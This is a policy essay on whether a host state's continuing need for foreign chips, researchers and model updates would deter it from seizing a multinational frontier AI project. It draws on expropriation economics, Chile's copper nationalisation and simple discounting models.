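# Continuing dependence on chips, researchers and updates as a check on host seizure of joint AI projects

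## Joint AI projects, host states and the obsolescing bargain

In a joint AI project, several states pool money, computing equipment and researchers to build an AI system that few of them could afford alone. The most capable AI systems at a given time are called the *frontier*. Staying at the frontier has become so expensive that some researchers ask whether states could build AI together, as they have built satellites, aircraft and particle accelerators. Nobody had tried this at the frontier by 2025. Bostrom noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no international organisation ran a frontier project and no national government was publicly known to run one.

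Suppose a dozen states found a joint AI project. They share the cost under a treaty, and each sends some of its researchers. Most of the computers end up in one country because of money and electricity. Three years later, the project produces a much better system than anyone had expected. Officials of the host country then arrive at the main site, collect the foreign researchers' badges and announce that their government will run the project from now on. The other eleven states can protest under the treaty, but the host controls the police at the site.

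The *host state* is the country where the project's main facilities are located. A *minority partner* is a state that contributes but neither hosts the main facilities nor holds a controlling share. A *seizure* occurs when the host takes control of facilities, staff or models in breach of the agreement. The minority partners' remaining bargaining power depends on what the system still needs. If it needs new chips, scarce researchers and further training, and the partners supply these, they can stop supplying them (a *cut-off*), and the seized system will fall behind the frontier. A host that expects this may decide against a seizure.

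### What three proposals give the host

The most concrete plan with a named host is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It calls the plan work in progress and models it on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four states that matter to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the votes and host half of the project's data centres. The other eight founders would share 15% of the votes, and the rest would go to later investors and to countries that agree not to train their own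 frontier models.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Releasing a model, or changing the values that developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought puts so much of the project in the United States because the country would otherwise have little reason to join, and because electricity is cheaper and easier to expand there. It also worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. To guard against this, it proposes giving every founder a kill switch, encrypting the finished model and spreading the pieces among the founders.

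Forethought also lists threats that the other states could make. The chip-supply states could refuse to sell the United States processors or the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and any state could forbid its citizens to work on American projects. But these threats are meant to get the United States to join the project, and Forethought adds that they might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining. A threat made after a seizure is less likely to work, because by then the host has the system and has already decided that it is worth breaking a treaty for.

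Bostrom, a philosopher, prefers a company to a treaty body for developing AGI. In his model, one or more corporations, probably based in the United States, develop it while people and governments worldwide buy shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any single country. The host government keeps its regulatory powers, so it can block a product, halt development until the company meets a safety standard, or insist on vetting technical staff. Bostrom asks the host to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

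Bostrom doesn't take that promise for granted. The American government can already make firms accept and prioritise its orders under the Defense Production Act, and he thinks AGI companies may be easier to expropriate than arms makers because they would earn enormous profits and employ few people. So he would place some data centres, and perhaps the models themselves, in other countries. A confiscation at home would then miss part of the assets, and other governments could, as a last resort, seize what was on their own territory. The host could still use what it held, but it would no longer be the sole owner of a working system. Bostrom also suggests learning from oil and mining companies, which have long had to build expensive things in countries whose governments they could not fully trust.

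*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that excludes both the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with real strength in AI research and computing but too small to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, because good researchers need to work near one another. The paper names no host and makes no provision for a member that takes over the facility on its soil. Its main concern is that foreign suppliers might cut the members off.

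According to its notes, the plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, which in practice means American ones. If one bridge power seized a core facility, the United States would therefore be the state best placed to cut off its supply of new hardware, but it is not a member and would have its own view of the dispute.

### What a host would be taking

A host state that seized the main site would get a large number of chips. These specialised processors, wired together by the tens of thousands, provide *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Jupiter, a publicly owned supercomputer in Germany that Abecassis and colleagues count among the assets their partnership could draw on, has 24,000 of them.

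The developers use these chips for *training runs*, in which a computer processes an enormous quantity of text and other data and gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system gets better at its task. The finished numbers, called *model weights*, are what the money has bought, and they are stored as a file. A host that seizes the weights can copy them and run them at once on the chips it already holds, unless the partners have encrypted them.

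The remaining inputs are data, staff and electricity. Most training data is public, and the expensive part is what experts write or label by hand. Staff design the training runs and work out why a run has gone wrong. The projects need so much electricity that its supply helps determine where anyone can build.

A host that seizes a joint AI project has to keep developing its models to stay competitive. Abecassis and colleagues point out that this takes several training runs and many experiments for each generation of models, and quick recovery from approaches that fail. A system that stops receiving this work keeps its abilities but falls behind other systems. Its *lag* is the number of months by which it trails the best one. It therefore helps to sort the inputs by whether the host gets them once and for all or has to keep receiving them.

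| Input | In the host's hands on the day of seizure | What must keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Every processor already installed | Newer processors, more of them, and spare parts |
| Weights | The finished models | Later models, if the partners train them elsewhere |
| Staff | The host's own nationals and what they have learned | Foreign researchers and engineers |
| Data | Everything already collected | New expert labelling, partners' own datasets |
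| Software and methods | The current code | Updates and newly discovered methods |
| Power | The site's connection to the grid | Electricity, normally from the host itself |

The last row shows why a constant need does not by itself give the partners leverage. A data centre needs electricity every second, but the host supplies it, and under Forethought's plan cheap electricity is part of the reason for choosing that host. *Continuing dependence* here exists only where the project needs an ongoing supply of an input and the partners provide it.

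### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who led a large Harvard study of multinational companies, described this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the *obsolescing bargain*. Eden, Lenway and Schuler lay out its steps in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A copper mine illustrates them best, since Vernon had natural resources in mind.

Before a foreign mining company digs, it can choose among countries, and it has capital and engineering skill that the government lacks, so the government offers good terms. Once the company has spent heavily on shafts and smelters that it can't take home, its threat to go elsewhere loses most of its force. The mine may also prove far more profitable than either side foresaw, and as the profits flow abroad, the old terms look worse to the government. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, which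 makes the company easier to replace. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) quotes Vernon's later description of the host's attitude: "What have you done for me lately?" The government asks for higher taxes, then perhaps for a share of the ownership, and may finally take the whole mine.

Chile went through nearly all of this with two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott. The mines were old by the 1950s, but Chile wanted new investment in them, which returned the companies to the bargaining position of investors who had not yet built. According to *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025), Chile replaced a flat 65% tax on profits in 1955 with a sliding scale that began at 75% and fell to 50% for a company that doubled its output. Kennecott still told the Chilean Congress that it planned no large new investment. According to *Transnational Strategies of Protection and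 Defense by Multinational Corporations* (Moran, 1973), this hardened Chile's determination to take over Kennecott's mine, El Teniente, as soon as Chileans had the skills to run it.

The price of copper then rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the Chilean left complained that foreigners were pocketing the windfall. In 1967 the state bought 51% of Kennecott's subsidiary but left Kennecott to manage it. Kennecott lent the new joint company $80 million for an expansion. In 1969 Anaconda sold 51% of its two main mines, and a new tax rule gave Chile 91% of any revenue from prices above 60 cents. In July 1971 Congress unanimously passed a constitutional amendment that nationalised all of these mines.

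Chile's mines kept producing after nationalisation. The country produced about 712,000 tonnes of copper in 1971, which by Moran's figures was 13% more than in the companies' best year. This somewhat overstates the host's success, because nationalisation came only halfway through the year and the companies had already begun to expand the mines. The companies had also projected over a million tonnes, and unit costs reportedly rose a good deal. Still, Chile remained the world's second-largest copper exporter, and its copper sold at the London price because the change of ownership had not made the metal any worse.

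Sources disagree on what the companies received for their mines. Edwards writes that neither company was compensated, because Chile deducted all profits above 12% of book value since 1955 and calculated that the companies owed it about $400 million. Eden and colleagues write that Kennecott got nearly full compensation, thanks to the alliances it had built inside and outside Chile. Moran's notes probably explain the difference. Moran puts Kennecott's compensation at $80 million plus interest, which looks like the repayment of its expansion loan, and adds that the company was still claiming about $178 million for its shares. If so, Kennecott recovered its loan but received nothing for its shares. Either way, its protection came from lawyers, creditors and governments, and hardly at all from the mine's need for the company.

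### Industries whose technology keeps moving

Vernon did not think every foreign investor would lose its bargaining power in this way. Kobrin (1987) reports in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* that Vernon accepted that companies regained their initial advantages when their industry's technology became more intensive or its efficient scale grew. Kobrin gives the example of oil companies, which won back some bargaining power once production moved into deep water and difficult fields, where their skills were needed again. Kobrin's own study of manufacturing firms largely supported the exception.

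A government that seizes a copper mine gets ore that will not become obsolete, but if it seizes a factory in a fast-moving industry, it gets this year's product while the company develops next year's in its laboratories abroad. Eden and colleagues say that a bargain need not obsolesce while the company can keep supplying new investment and technology. They also report that most scholars of international business now consider Vernon's model out of date, largely because companies so often kept their bargaining power. That finding weakens the model as a general law but rather strengthens the exception for companies that keep supplying new technology.

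Frontier AI seems to be an extreme case of the two conditions Vernon named, growing scale and changing technology. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. These projections extrapolate past growth, and some forecasts in their notes are several times higher, but scale grows under all of them. If the partners provide a good part of that growth, a host that breaks the agreement and seizes the system gets one that immediately starts to become outdated.

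The comparison with Chile has weak points, though. Chile lacked the engineers that the companies had, whereas the host in Forethought's proposal would start with far more of its own resources. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that it controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. The project would also hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the development, so the host might have most of the know-how from the beginning. The minority partners' strongest remaining leverage would be the chip supply chain, but only four of the founders were chosen for their place in it.

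The risk of a seized system falling behind also matters only if it has rivals. Forethought proposes that members stop training frontier models outside the project, which would give it a near-monopoly. A host that seized the only frontier system would stay ahead until its former partners or an outsider such as China built a better one, and the partners would have to restart their own frontier training. The bridge-power partnership, by contrast, would be trying to catch up with American and Chinese laboratories, which would keep working whatever happened inside the partnership.

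The effect of a cut-off also depends on what the host wants the system for. A copper mine earns its owner money over decades, and a government that seized an AI system might likewise want it for years of ordinary economic use. It would then lose more each year as the system fell further behind. But the government might instead want one decisive military or political advantage soon, as in Forethought's worry about a takeover just after the arrival of AGI. A cut-off that takes two years to do damage may come too late to stop such a host.

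## The case that continuing dependence protects minority partners

Governments can take any foreign property on their territory, but they usually don't. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite Kobrin's count of at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries that foreign owners were forced to give up between 1960 and 1976. By book value, those firms made up only 4.4% of the foreign-owned stock in those countries. Another estimate, for 1956 to 1972, is nearly 20%, though Cuba accounts for most of it.

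Economists think host governments refrain from seizing foreign investments partly because of what they would lose. Fear of courts does not explain this restraint, because even the main international forum for investment disputes cannot make a government pay more than it is willing to. People who think minority partners in a joint AI project would keep real leverage argue that a host that seized the project would likewise lose access to chips, researchers and new models.

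### Staff who leave with their skills

In *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982, published in the *Economic Journal* in 1984), Eaton and Gersovitz model a country that makes one product from labour, capital and management. When the foreigners leave, the capital (plant, equipment and stocks) stays behind, but they take the management (technical knowledge, organisation and access to overseas markets) with them.

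A joint project's output depends on its capital, managers and labour. If the host seizes the capital, it keeps all the output and pays the foreign partners nothing, but output falls because only the host's own managers remain. The host gains from seizure only if the whole of this smaller output is worth more than its income under the agreement.

Suppose, using invented figures, that output is proportional to the number of managers raised to the power 0.3, and that foreigners make up nine-tenths of the managers. If they all leave after a seizure, output falls to about half (0.1 to the power 0.3 is 0.50), so a host that was already getting more than half of the output would lose by seizing. If foreigners made up only half of the managers, output would fall to 81%, and the agreement would have to give the host more than 81% to deter it. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how many managers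 the host already has. A host with no managers would produce nothing under this formula, so it would never have a reason to seize.

In a joint AI project, the data centres would be the capital, and the foreign researchers would be the managers who can leave. The argument is therefore strongest when the host provides land and electricity and others provide the expertise, and weaker for a host like the United States.

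Investors in this model foresee what the host will do and stop investing just before seizure becomes worthwhile. In the basic version, seizures therefore never happen, but the threat of seizure keeps projects smaller than they would otherwise be. This also weakens the evidence from the low number of seizures, since some foreign property may have been safe only because its owners kept it small.

Eaton and Gersovitz also find that a host can gain from a penalty on its own seizures. If many investors compete to enter the country, a heavier penalty lets them invest more without risk, and the country's income rises. Defenders of continuing dependence can use this to explain why a host would accept it. Partners will put more chips and people into a country that would suffer if it took them. The result reverses if the host faces a single investor with a monopoly, because the investor can then pay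 the host less. Partners who bargained as one bloc might be in that position, and the host would have good reason to resist depending on them.

All of this assumes that the foreigners leave and that the host can't hire other foreigners to replace them. Eaton and Gersovitz admit that a firm gains nothing from punishing a seizure unless it wants a reputation for doing so. Without such reputations, hosts would always seize foreign assets and nobody would invest abroad.

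### Investment that has not yet arrived

Thomas and Worrall look at a continuing relationship, rather than the single period in Eaton and Gersovitz, so their host stands to lose future investment. In each period the company decides how much to invest, the factory produces, and the host either takes its agreed payment or confiscates the whole output. The company can't turn to a court, but it can refuse ever to invest again. An agreement lasts only if future payments to the host are worth more to it than one confiscation. Thomas and Worrall call such an agreement *self-enforcing*.

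Continuing dependence protects minority partners only if the relationship has no known end. In a known last period, the host would have nothing further to lose and would confiscate, so the company would not invest. The period before would then become the last one in practice, and the same reasoning would rule out investment in every earlier period. A joint AI project would have this problem if its members expected to finish, for instance by building a system so capable that further contributions no longer mattered. The protection therefore depends on members expecting each model to have a successor worth waiting for.

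Suppose the company invests the same amount every year and the host always gets the same share. This agreement can be self-enforcing if the share is large enough and the host cares enough about the future. If not, the company can invest less, which reduces the host's temptation to break the agreement. Thomas and Worrall find that postponing the host's payments works better. As the larger payments come closer, the host has more to lose by breaking the agreement, so the company can safely invest more. Investment therefore starts low and rises, in some cases to the level that would be best if contracts were enforceable.

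The company's expected returns fall over time, which the published 1994 version presents as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Minority partners might accept a similar decline, because there would be no seizure and they would keep their place in the project while the host's share of the benefits grew.

In the model, a year of unusually high output also makes confiscation more tempting, so the company has to promise the host more in later years. The equivalent in a joint AI project would be a new system that turned out much better than expected. Partners could then hold the agreement together only if they could credibly offer the host a larger share, or a further system that it wanted even more.

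Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms split their investments into stages, even where one large plant would have been cheaper, so that they had something new to offer whenever a government pressed them. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. One executive explained that the company wanted to "make sure the incentives are still there".

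A threat loses its force once someone has carried it out in full. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American oil companies, and in 1963 the United States cut off its aid, as a new law required. Sri Lanka then took virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had no more aid to lose. The comparison with AI is loose, because Sri Lanka's petrol stations did not need American aid to operate, but partners who withdrew chips, staff and software all at once would also have nothing left to offer in exchange for the project's return.

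### Evidence from factories and oil fields

If dependence protects foreign owners, governments should seize simple industries before complicated ones. *Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp, 2012) makes this prediction explicitly. In its model, a company that runs its plant better than the government could has "endogenous property rights", meaning that its skill protects its property where the law does not. The size of that gap varies by industry, which determines the order of seizures. The model also shows that a government may become worse off by becoming more competent. The reason is probably close to the one Eaton and Gersovitz give, that foreigners invest less where the host could manage without them.

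Kobrin had already tested the wider bargaining theory in 1987. The study began with 203 large American companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad. Kobrin dropped oil and mining companies, conglomerates that fitted no single industry, and companies in industries that mostly export, such as aircraft. Of the remaining 162, 139 had factories in developing countries. Kobrin drew the data from a postal survey and public records, and the final sample had 563 subsidiaries in 49 countries.

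Kobrin measured bargaining success by the percentage of each subsidiary that its American parent owned. Many governments wanted local owners to hold part of such firms, so a parent that kept full ownership had presumably bargained well. Because ownership can't exceed 100%, the measure could understate the bargaining strength of parents that reached that limit. Kobrin therefore used a Tobit regression, a method designed for outcomes with such a ceiling.

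Kobrin found support for the bargaining theory, but he did not find that manufacturing companies had the built-in loss of power that Vernon had described for mines. Power could shift to the host where technology was mature and the subsidiary had few links to the parent's worldwide production. Where technology kept changing and production crossed borders, the company lost bargaining power very slowly, and its position might even improve.

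Research spending mattered more than global integration, although the two are hard to separate because research-heavy industries such as computers also tend to be globally integrated. In 1982 American companies spent $37.6 billion on research by or for the parent companies at home and only $260 million on research by or for subsidiaries in developing countries, so nearly all the work on new products was out of a host's reach.

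The study is limited as evidence about seizure. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, though the results barely changed when Kobrin controlled for them. A more serious problem is that ownership share is a poor measure of how well a parent did. A parent with 60% did badly if it wanted the whole subsidiary and the government would have settled for half. It did rather well if it wanted only two-thirds and the government had hoped to leave it 40%. A company that gives up some shares in a negotiation also has not suffered what the partners of a seized AI project would.

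Other studies have similar findings. Eden and colleagues describe Vachani's work on American, British and European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985, which separated the result of a single negotiation from the trend over several. Companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their bargains from obsolescing over the long run. In Mexico's car industry, Bennett and Sharpe found that the government was strongest when the carmakers wanted to enter. Its power then declined, partly because the carmakers built ties with local suppliers and dealers and partly because they kept promising new technology.

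Dependence has some effect even in oil, the classic case of a seizable asset. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) examines how far oil companies shielded governments from swings in the oil price, using 2,468 agreements with 38 countries. A company that does this keeps the windfall when prices rise, which is when a government is most tempted to seize. Companies gave more of this protection to countries for which seizure would be costly, and less to countries with expertise in producing oil. The companies apparently relied on the host's dependence when they wrote their contracts. But the study also found that seizures occur even under the best possible contracts if the company doesn't know how much a seizure would cost the host. Minority partners would have the same problem, since a host has good reason to hide how well it could manage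 alone.

Thomas and Worrall read the manufacturing evidence less favourably than Kobrin. They think hosts' returns tend to grow in manufacturing too, and that only especially strong forces could reverse this. The two views are compatible if dependence protects a foreign owner against seizure better than it protects the owner's share of the profits.

### What an AI host would have to replace

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, applies the argument directly to AI. It urges democracies to build more data centres together, but warns that hosting a data centre does not give a country control of the AI inside it. The chips and networking equipment still come from foreign supply chains. And because AI systems need frequent updates to remain competitive, any version that runs in a local data centre "will fall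 behind without ongoing access to the provider".

According to the paper, chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building a current data centre, and operators replace them every three to six years. Measured by cost, most of what a host would seize is therefore equipment that wears out or becomes outdated, and most hosts would have to buy replacements abroad.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues state their claim about updates without estimating how quickly the local version would fall behind. They also have in mind cases such as a Microsoft data centre in Kenya, where the company that trains the models is in another country. A joint project might train its models on the host's own soil, with staff who live there, so a seizure could capture a good part of the provider too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the host can tax a data centre, regulate it and push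 for knowledge transfer, since, as in Vernon's account, its owner has already sunk the capital.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that continuing dependence protects minority partners even when the host is the United States, where the argument looks weakest. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, with the data centres in the United States under American security. A few companies control most of the resources the partnership needs, and many of them are in allied countries. They include the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML, suppliers in South Korea and Japan, and, most importantly, TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity.

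The United States could not easily find other suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. American subsidies aim to bring some of the chip industry to the United States, but Belfield thinks it is unclear how well they will work and notes that TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan.

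These needs give the allies leverage in two ways. Before the project starts, they can threaten to build one of their own. Belfield mentions a reported European proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research, which could become the core of a rival project combining Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian talent. Even if the rival failed, withholding these resources would slow an American project relative to China. Once the project is running, the allies can leave. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and merely consult the others, but thinks it would still have to keep most of them more or less on board to stop them leaving.

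Only the leverage that partners get from being able to leave helps against a seizure, and not every resource on Belfield's list provides it. Canadian or French electricity could power a rival project, but withdrawing it would not affect a data centre already running in Texas. Researchers who had moved to the United States might decide to stay there. New chips do provide this leverage, because they come from factories that an American government could not seize without confronting another state.

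Belfield also doubts whether the allies could carry out such a threat. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain and France could replace the American guarantee. Taiwan might own the most important input and still not dare to withhold it. Belfield regards a project without the United States as second-best, though it may be credible enough to get the allies included properly.

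A footnote in the same paper cites the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, as a warning. Britain and Canada contributed research and some scientists, but they had no part in the project's decisions and got no access to the bomb after the war. On Belfield's account, their contribution was mainly to hand things over. Defenders of continuing dependence want minority partners to avoid that position.

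Belfield's own plan would partly avoid it. The partners would first buy one generation of chips together for a pilot project. If the pilot went well, they would buy the next generation, and so on. At each step the host would still be waiting for the most valuable delivery, much as investments rise over time in Thomas and Worrall's model.

### An illustrative model of the host's choice

A small model puts these arguments together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

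Let V be the value that the joint system produces in a year, after running costs. Under the agreement, the host gets a share s of V, where s is between 0 and 1. The discount factor b measures how much the host cares about the future. If b is 0.9, the host values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit today. The decay rate d is the share of its value that a seized system loses each year after the partners cut it off.

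A host that cooperates gets sV every year. Next year's sV is worth bsV today, the following year's is worth b²sV, and so on, so the total, including this year, is sV/(1 − b). A host that seizes the project gets all of V this year. Next year the system produces only (1 − d)V, which is worth b(1 − d)V today, and the present value of each later year's output shrinks by the same factor, b(1 − d). The total is V/(1 − b(1 − d)).

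Suppose the host's share is half (s = 0.5) and its discount factor is 0.9. Cooperation is then worth 5V to the host. The value of seizure depends on how fast the system decays.

| Decay rate d | Value of seizure | Better choice for the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worthless after a year) | 1.0V | Cooperate |
| 0.5 | 1.8V | Cooperate |
| 0.25 | 3.1V | Cooperate |
| 0.11 | 5.0V | About equal |
| 0.1 | 5.3V | Seize |
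| 0 (no decay) | 10.0V | Seize |

The first row is roughly Thomas and Worrall's basic case, in which the host confiscates one year's output and then gets nothing. The last row represents a mine that never runs out. The break-even decay rate is (1 − b)(1 − s)/(bs), or about 0.11 here, so the host does better by keeping the agreement if a cut-off would make the system lose more than about 11% of its value every year. That threshold is low, which is the main reason to take the protective argument seriously.

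This deters seizure only if the host is patient enough, though. Even if the system loses half its value every year, a host that seized it would be ahead in total for the first four years and fall behind only in the fifth. Deterring a host that discounts the future more heavily would take faster decay.

The break-even decay rate also depends on the host's share. It rises to 26% if the share is 30% and falls to about 5% if the share is 70%. Partners who can't make the host more dependent could therefore protect themselves by giving it a larger share.

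Two changes make seizure less attractive. The first is an immediate loss of value when foreign staff leave, as managers do in Eaton and Gersovitz. At a decay rate of 10% the host would seize, but it would do better to cooperate if losing the staff also cut the system's value by more than 5% from the first day. The second is growth. If the joint system's yearly value grew by 5% while the agreement lasted, cooperation would be worth 9.1V, and a decay rate of just over 1% would be enough to deter the host.

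The model also leaves out factors that help the host. The host could train new models itself or find other suppliers, which would lower d over time, but the model keeps d fixed. The host might also want one quick advantage rather than years of use. Sanctions, lost trade and damaged alliances would make seizure less attractive, but the model leaves them out too. It also assumes that the host is a single actor that calculates correctly, although a government could easily overestimate how well its own engineers would cope.

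The model's most doubtful assumption may be that the partners go through with the cut-off. Their chip companies would lose a large customer, and the partners would lose whatever the system still gave them. The host could offer them a smaller share than before in return for resuming supplies, and they might prefer that to nothing. Thomas and Worrall recognise the same weakness in their own theory, since a company that has vowed never to invest again may later find it profitable to return. They devote part of their paper to agreements that would hold even if the company could change its mind. If the host expects the partners to settle, seizure gives it a year of the full value and then a renegotiated deal, which could be worth more than anything in the table.

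## The case that dependence gives weak protection

Sceptics can accept that a seized system would fall behind and still doubt that this would deter a host. A host that thinks the next year or two will settle everything has little reason to worry about losing chips due in year four. The partners might threaten a cut-off and then be unwilling to carry it out. Leverage that is real when the project starts may also weaken over time, as it did for many foreign companies in India after 1973.

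### A host in a hurry

In the illustrative model, a patient host (b = 0.9) with half of the system's value (s = 0.5) does better by cooperating if the system would lose more than about 11% of its value a year after a cut-off.

If b is instead 0.5, cooperation is worth 0.5V/(1 − 0.5), or 1V, down from 5V. If a cut-off halves the system's value every year (d = 0.5), seizure is worth V/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.33V, so the host is a third better off seizing the system. The break-even decay rate rises from 11% to 100%, so the host gains from seizure unless the system loses all its value after the first year.

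The partners could offer the host a larger share, but with a host this impatient the price is steep.

| Decay rate d | Value of seizure when b = 0.5 | Share the host would need in order to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worthless after a year) | 1.00V | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.33V | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1.60V | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.82V | 91% |

A discount factor of 0.5 is lower than any government uses to plan pensions, but b also falls if the host doubts that the agreement will still matter next year. If a host were as patient as before but saw only a 56% chance each year that the contest over AI would still be open a year later, it would act as if b were about 0.5 (0.9 × 0.56).

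Even a patient host might seize the project if it hoped to gain much more than a few years of output. With b at 0.9 and d at 0.5, cooperation is worth 3.2V more than seizure. But if seizure raised the host's chance of permanently dominating its rivals by ten percentage points, and the host valued that dominance at more than 32 years of the system's output, it would still seize the project.

Defenders of continuing dependence can fairly reply that seizure causes some losses immediately, and even an impatient host doesn't discount those. With b and d both at 0.5, seizure is no longer worthwhile if it also cuts the system's value by more than 25% immediately, for instance because the foreign staff leave or because the partners hold part of the key to the model weights. Against an impatient host, these immediate losses protect the partners far better than the threat of withholding the next shipment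 of chips.

Chips might still matter over a short period if the host is racing an outsider. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading cluster will rise sevenfold in three years. At that rate, a host that received no new chips would after one year have a cluster that cost about half as much as a leading one. A host that expected a close race might decide that it was a bad time to lose its suppliers.

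### Whether a short lead could be decisive

The timing argument holds only if a lead of a year or two could settle the contest. An advantage that large is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defined in an earlier book as one large enough for complete world domination. People who think a short lead could bring one usually expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which do the research faster, and so on.

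*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several statements of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because systems could go from about human level to well above it in that time. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has suggested that a temporary lead could become a durable one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the idea to world politics, where a state that won a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy.

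Some AI forecasts have also moved earlier. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Automated coding would not by itself give a government world domination, but a government that believed the forecast could reasonably think the important years were close.

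Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals. They suggest that a state at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to get far ahead, and its rivals can do a lot to prevent that. They can steal its model weights, because AI companies are unlikely to be able to keep out a determined state any time soon. They can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or sabotage or bomb its data centres.

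An intelligence explosion could give one government a large lead before others reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast development also makes that government more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case it would have no advantage to use. They admit that none of their points is conclusive, and their illustrative payoff table lowers the value of racing alone only from 4 to 3.

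Their argument is probably stronger for a joint project than for an ordinary race, because the former partners' researchers would already know the seized system's code and methods. With enough chips, they could catch up faster than an outsider. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that AI leads seem to erode much faster than talk of an arms race implies, mainly because training methods keep getting more efficient. It gives the example of a developer that improved on its competitors' efficiency by a factor of fifteen to twenty, though the full cost of development was probably much higher.

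Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, simulated two competing economies, one of which gets a head start in AI of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After that, the lead may fade as the follower imitates the leader, or grow as the leader reinvests its gains. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A three-month head start produced this result in 39% to 46% of runs, depending on how quickly capital could move, and a two-year head start in 58% to 62%.

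These shares are weak evidence of how likely dominance is. One parameter determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself, and Sytsma varied it from −0.30 to 0.50, a range that guaranteed an intelligence explosion in about five-eighths of the runs. The model also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

The timing is more useful for judging a host's motives. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. A host with a discount factor of 0.5 would value a benefit ten years away at about a thousandth of its full worth, so it would be unlikely to seize a project for economic dominance. It would need a faster benefit, most likely a military one. A host patient enough to wait ten years for dominance can also be deterred by the prospect of a slow decline.

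Sytsma also tested something close to a cut-off. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its building of new data centres. The strongest restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 92.8% of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 11.5% of cases with one. Acting earlier helped, though strong restrictions still worked only about a quarter of the time in an explosion. The simulated leader did not lose partners it had relied on, so a real cut-off might have more effect. But the results are bad news for minority partners, because a cut-off works least well in an intelligence explosion, when a host would be most tempted to seize the project.

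Dependence deters a host only if its leaders believe it matters. If they wrongly think that a short lead will be decisive, they may seize the project. Forethought considers two possibilities for American leaders. They may see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet, or they may expect an intelligence explosion, perhaps with a new growth regime in which the economy doubles every year. Forethought thinks the first is more likely, but that an international project is more likely to come about in the second. If so, more of the projects that get built would have hosts with short horizons than Forethought's forecast of leaders' views alone suggests.

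### Who would carry out the cut-off

Even a patient host may expect the partners to give in rather than lose sales and access to the system.

Suppose, in the model, that partners who give in resume supplies after a year and let the host keep 80% of the value, up from 50%. For a host with b at 0.9, seizure is then worth 8.2V if the partners settle and 1.8V if they cut off supplies for good and d is 0.5. Cooperation is worth 5V, almost exactly halfway between. So even when a cut-off would halve the system's value every year, the host does better by seizing if it thinks the partners are more likely to settle than to hold out.

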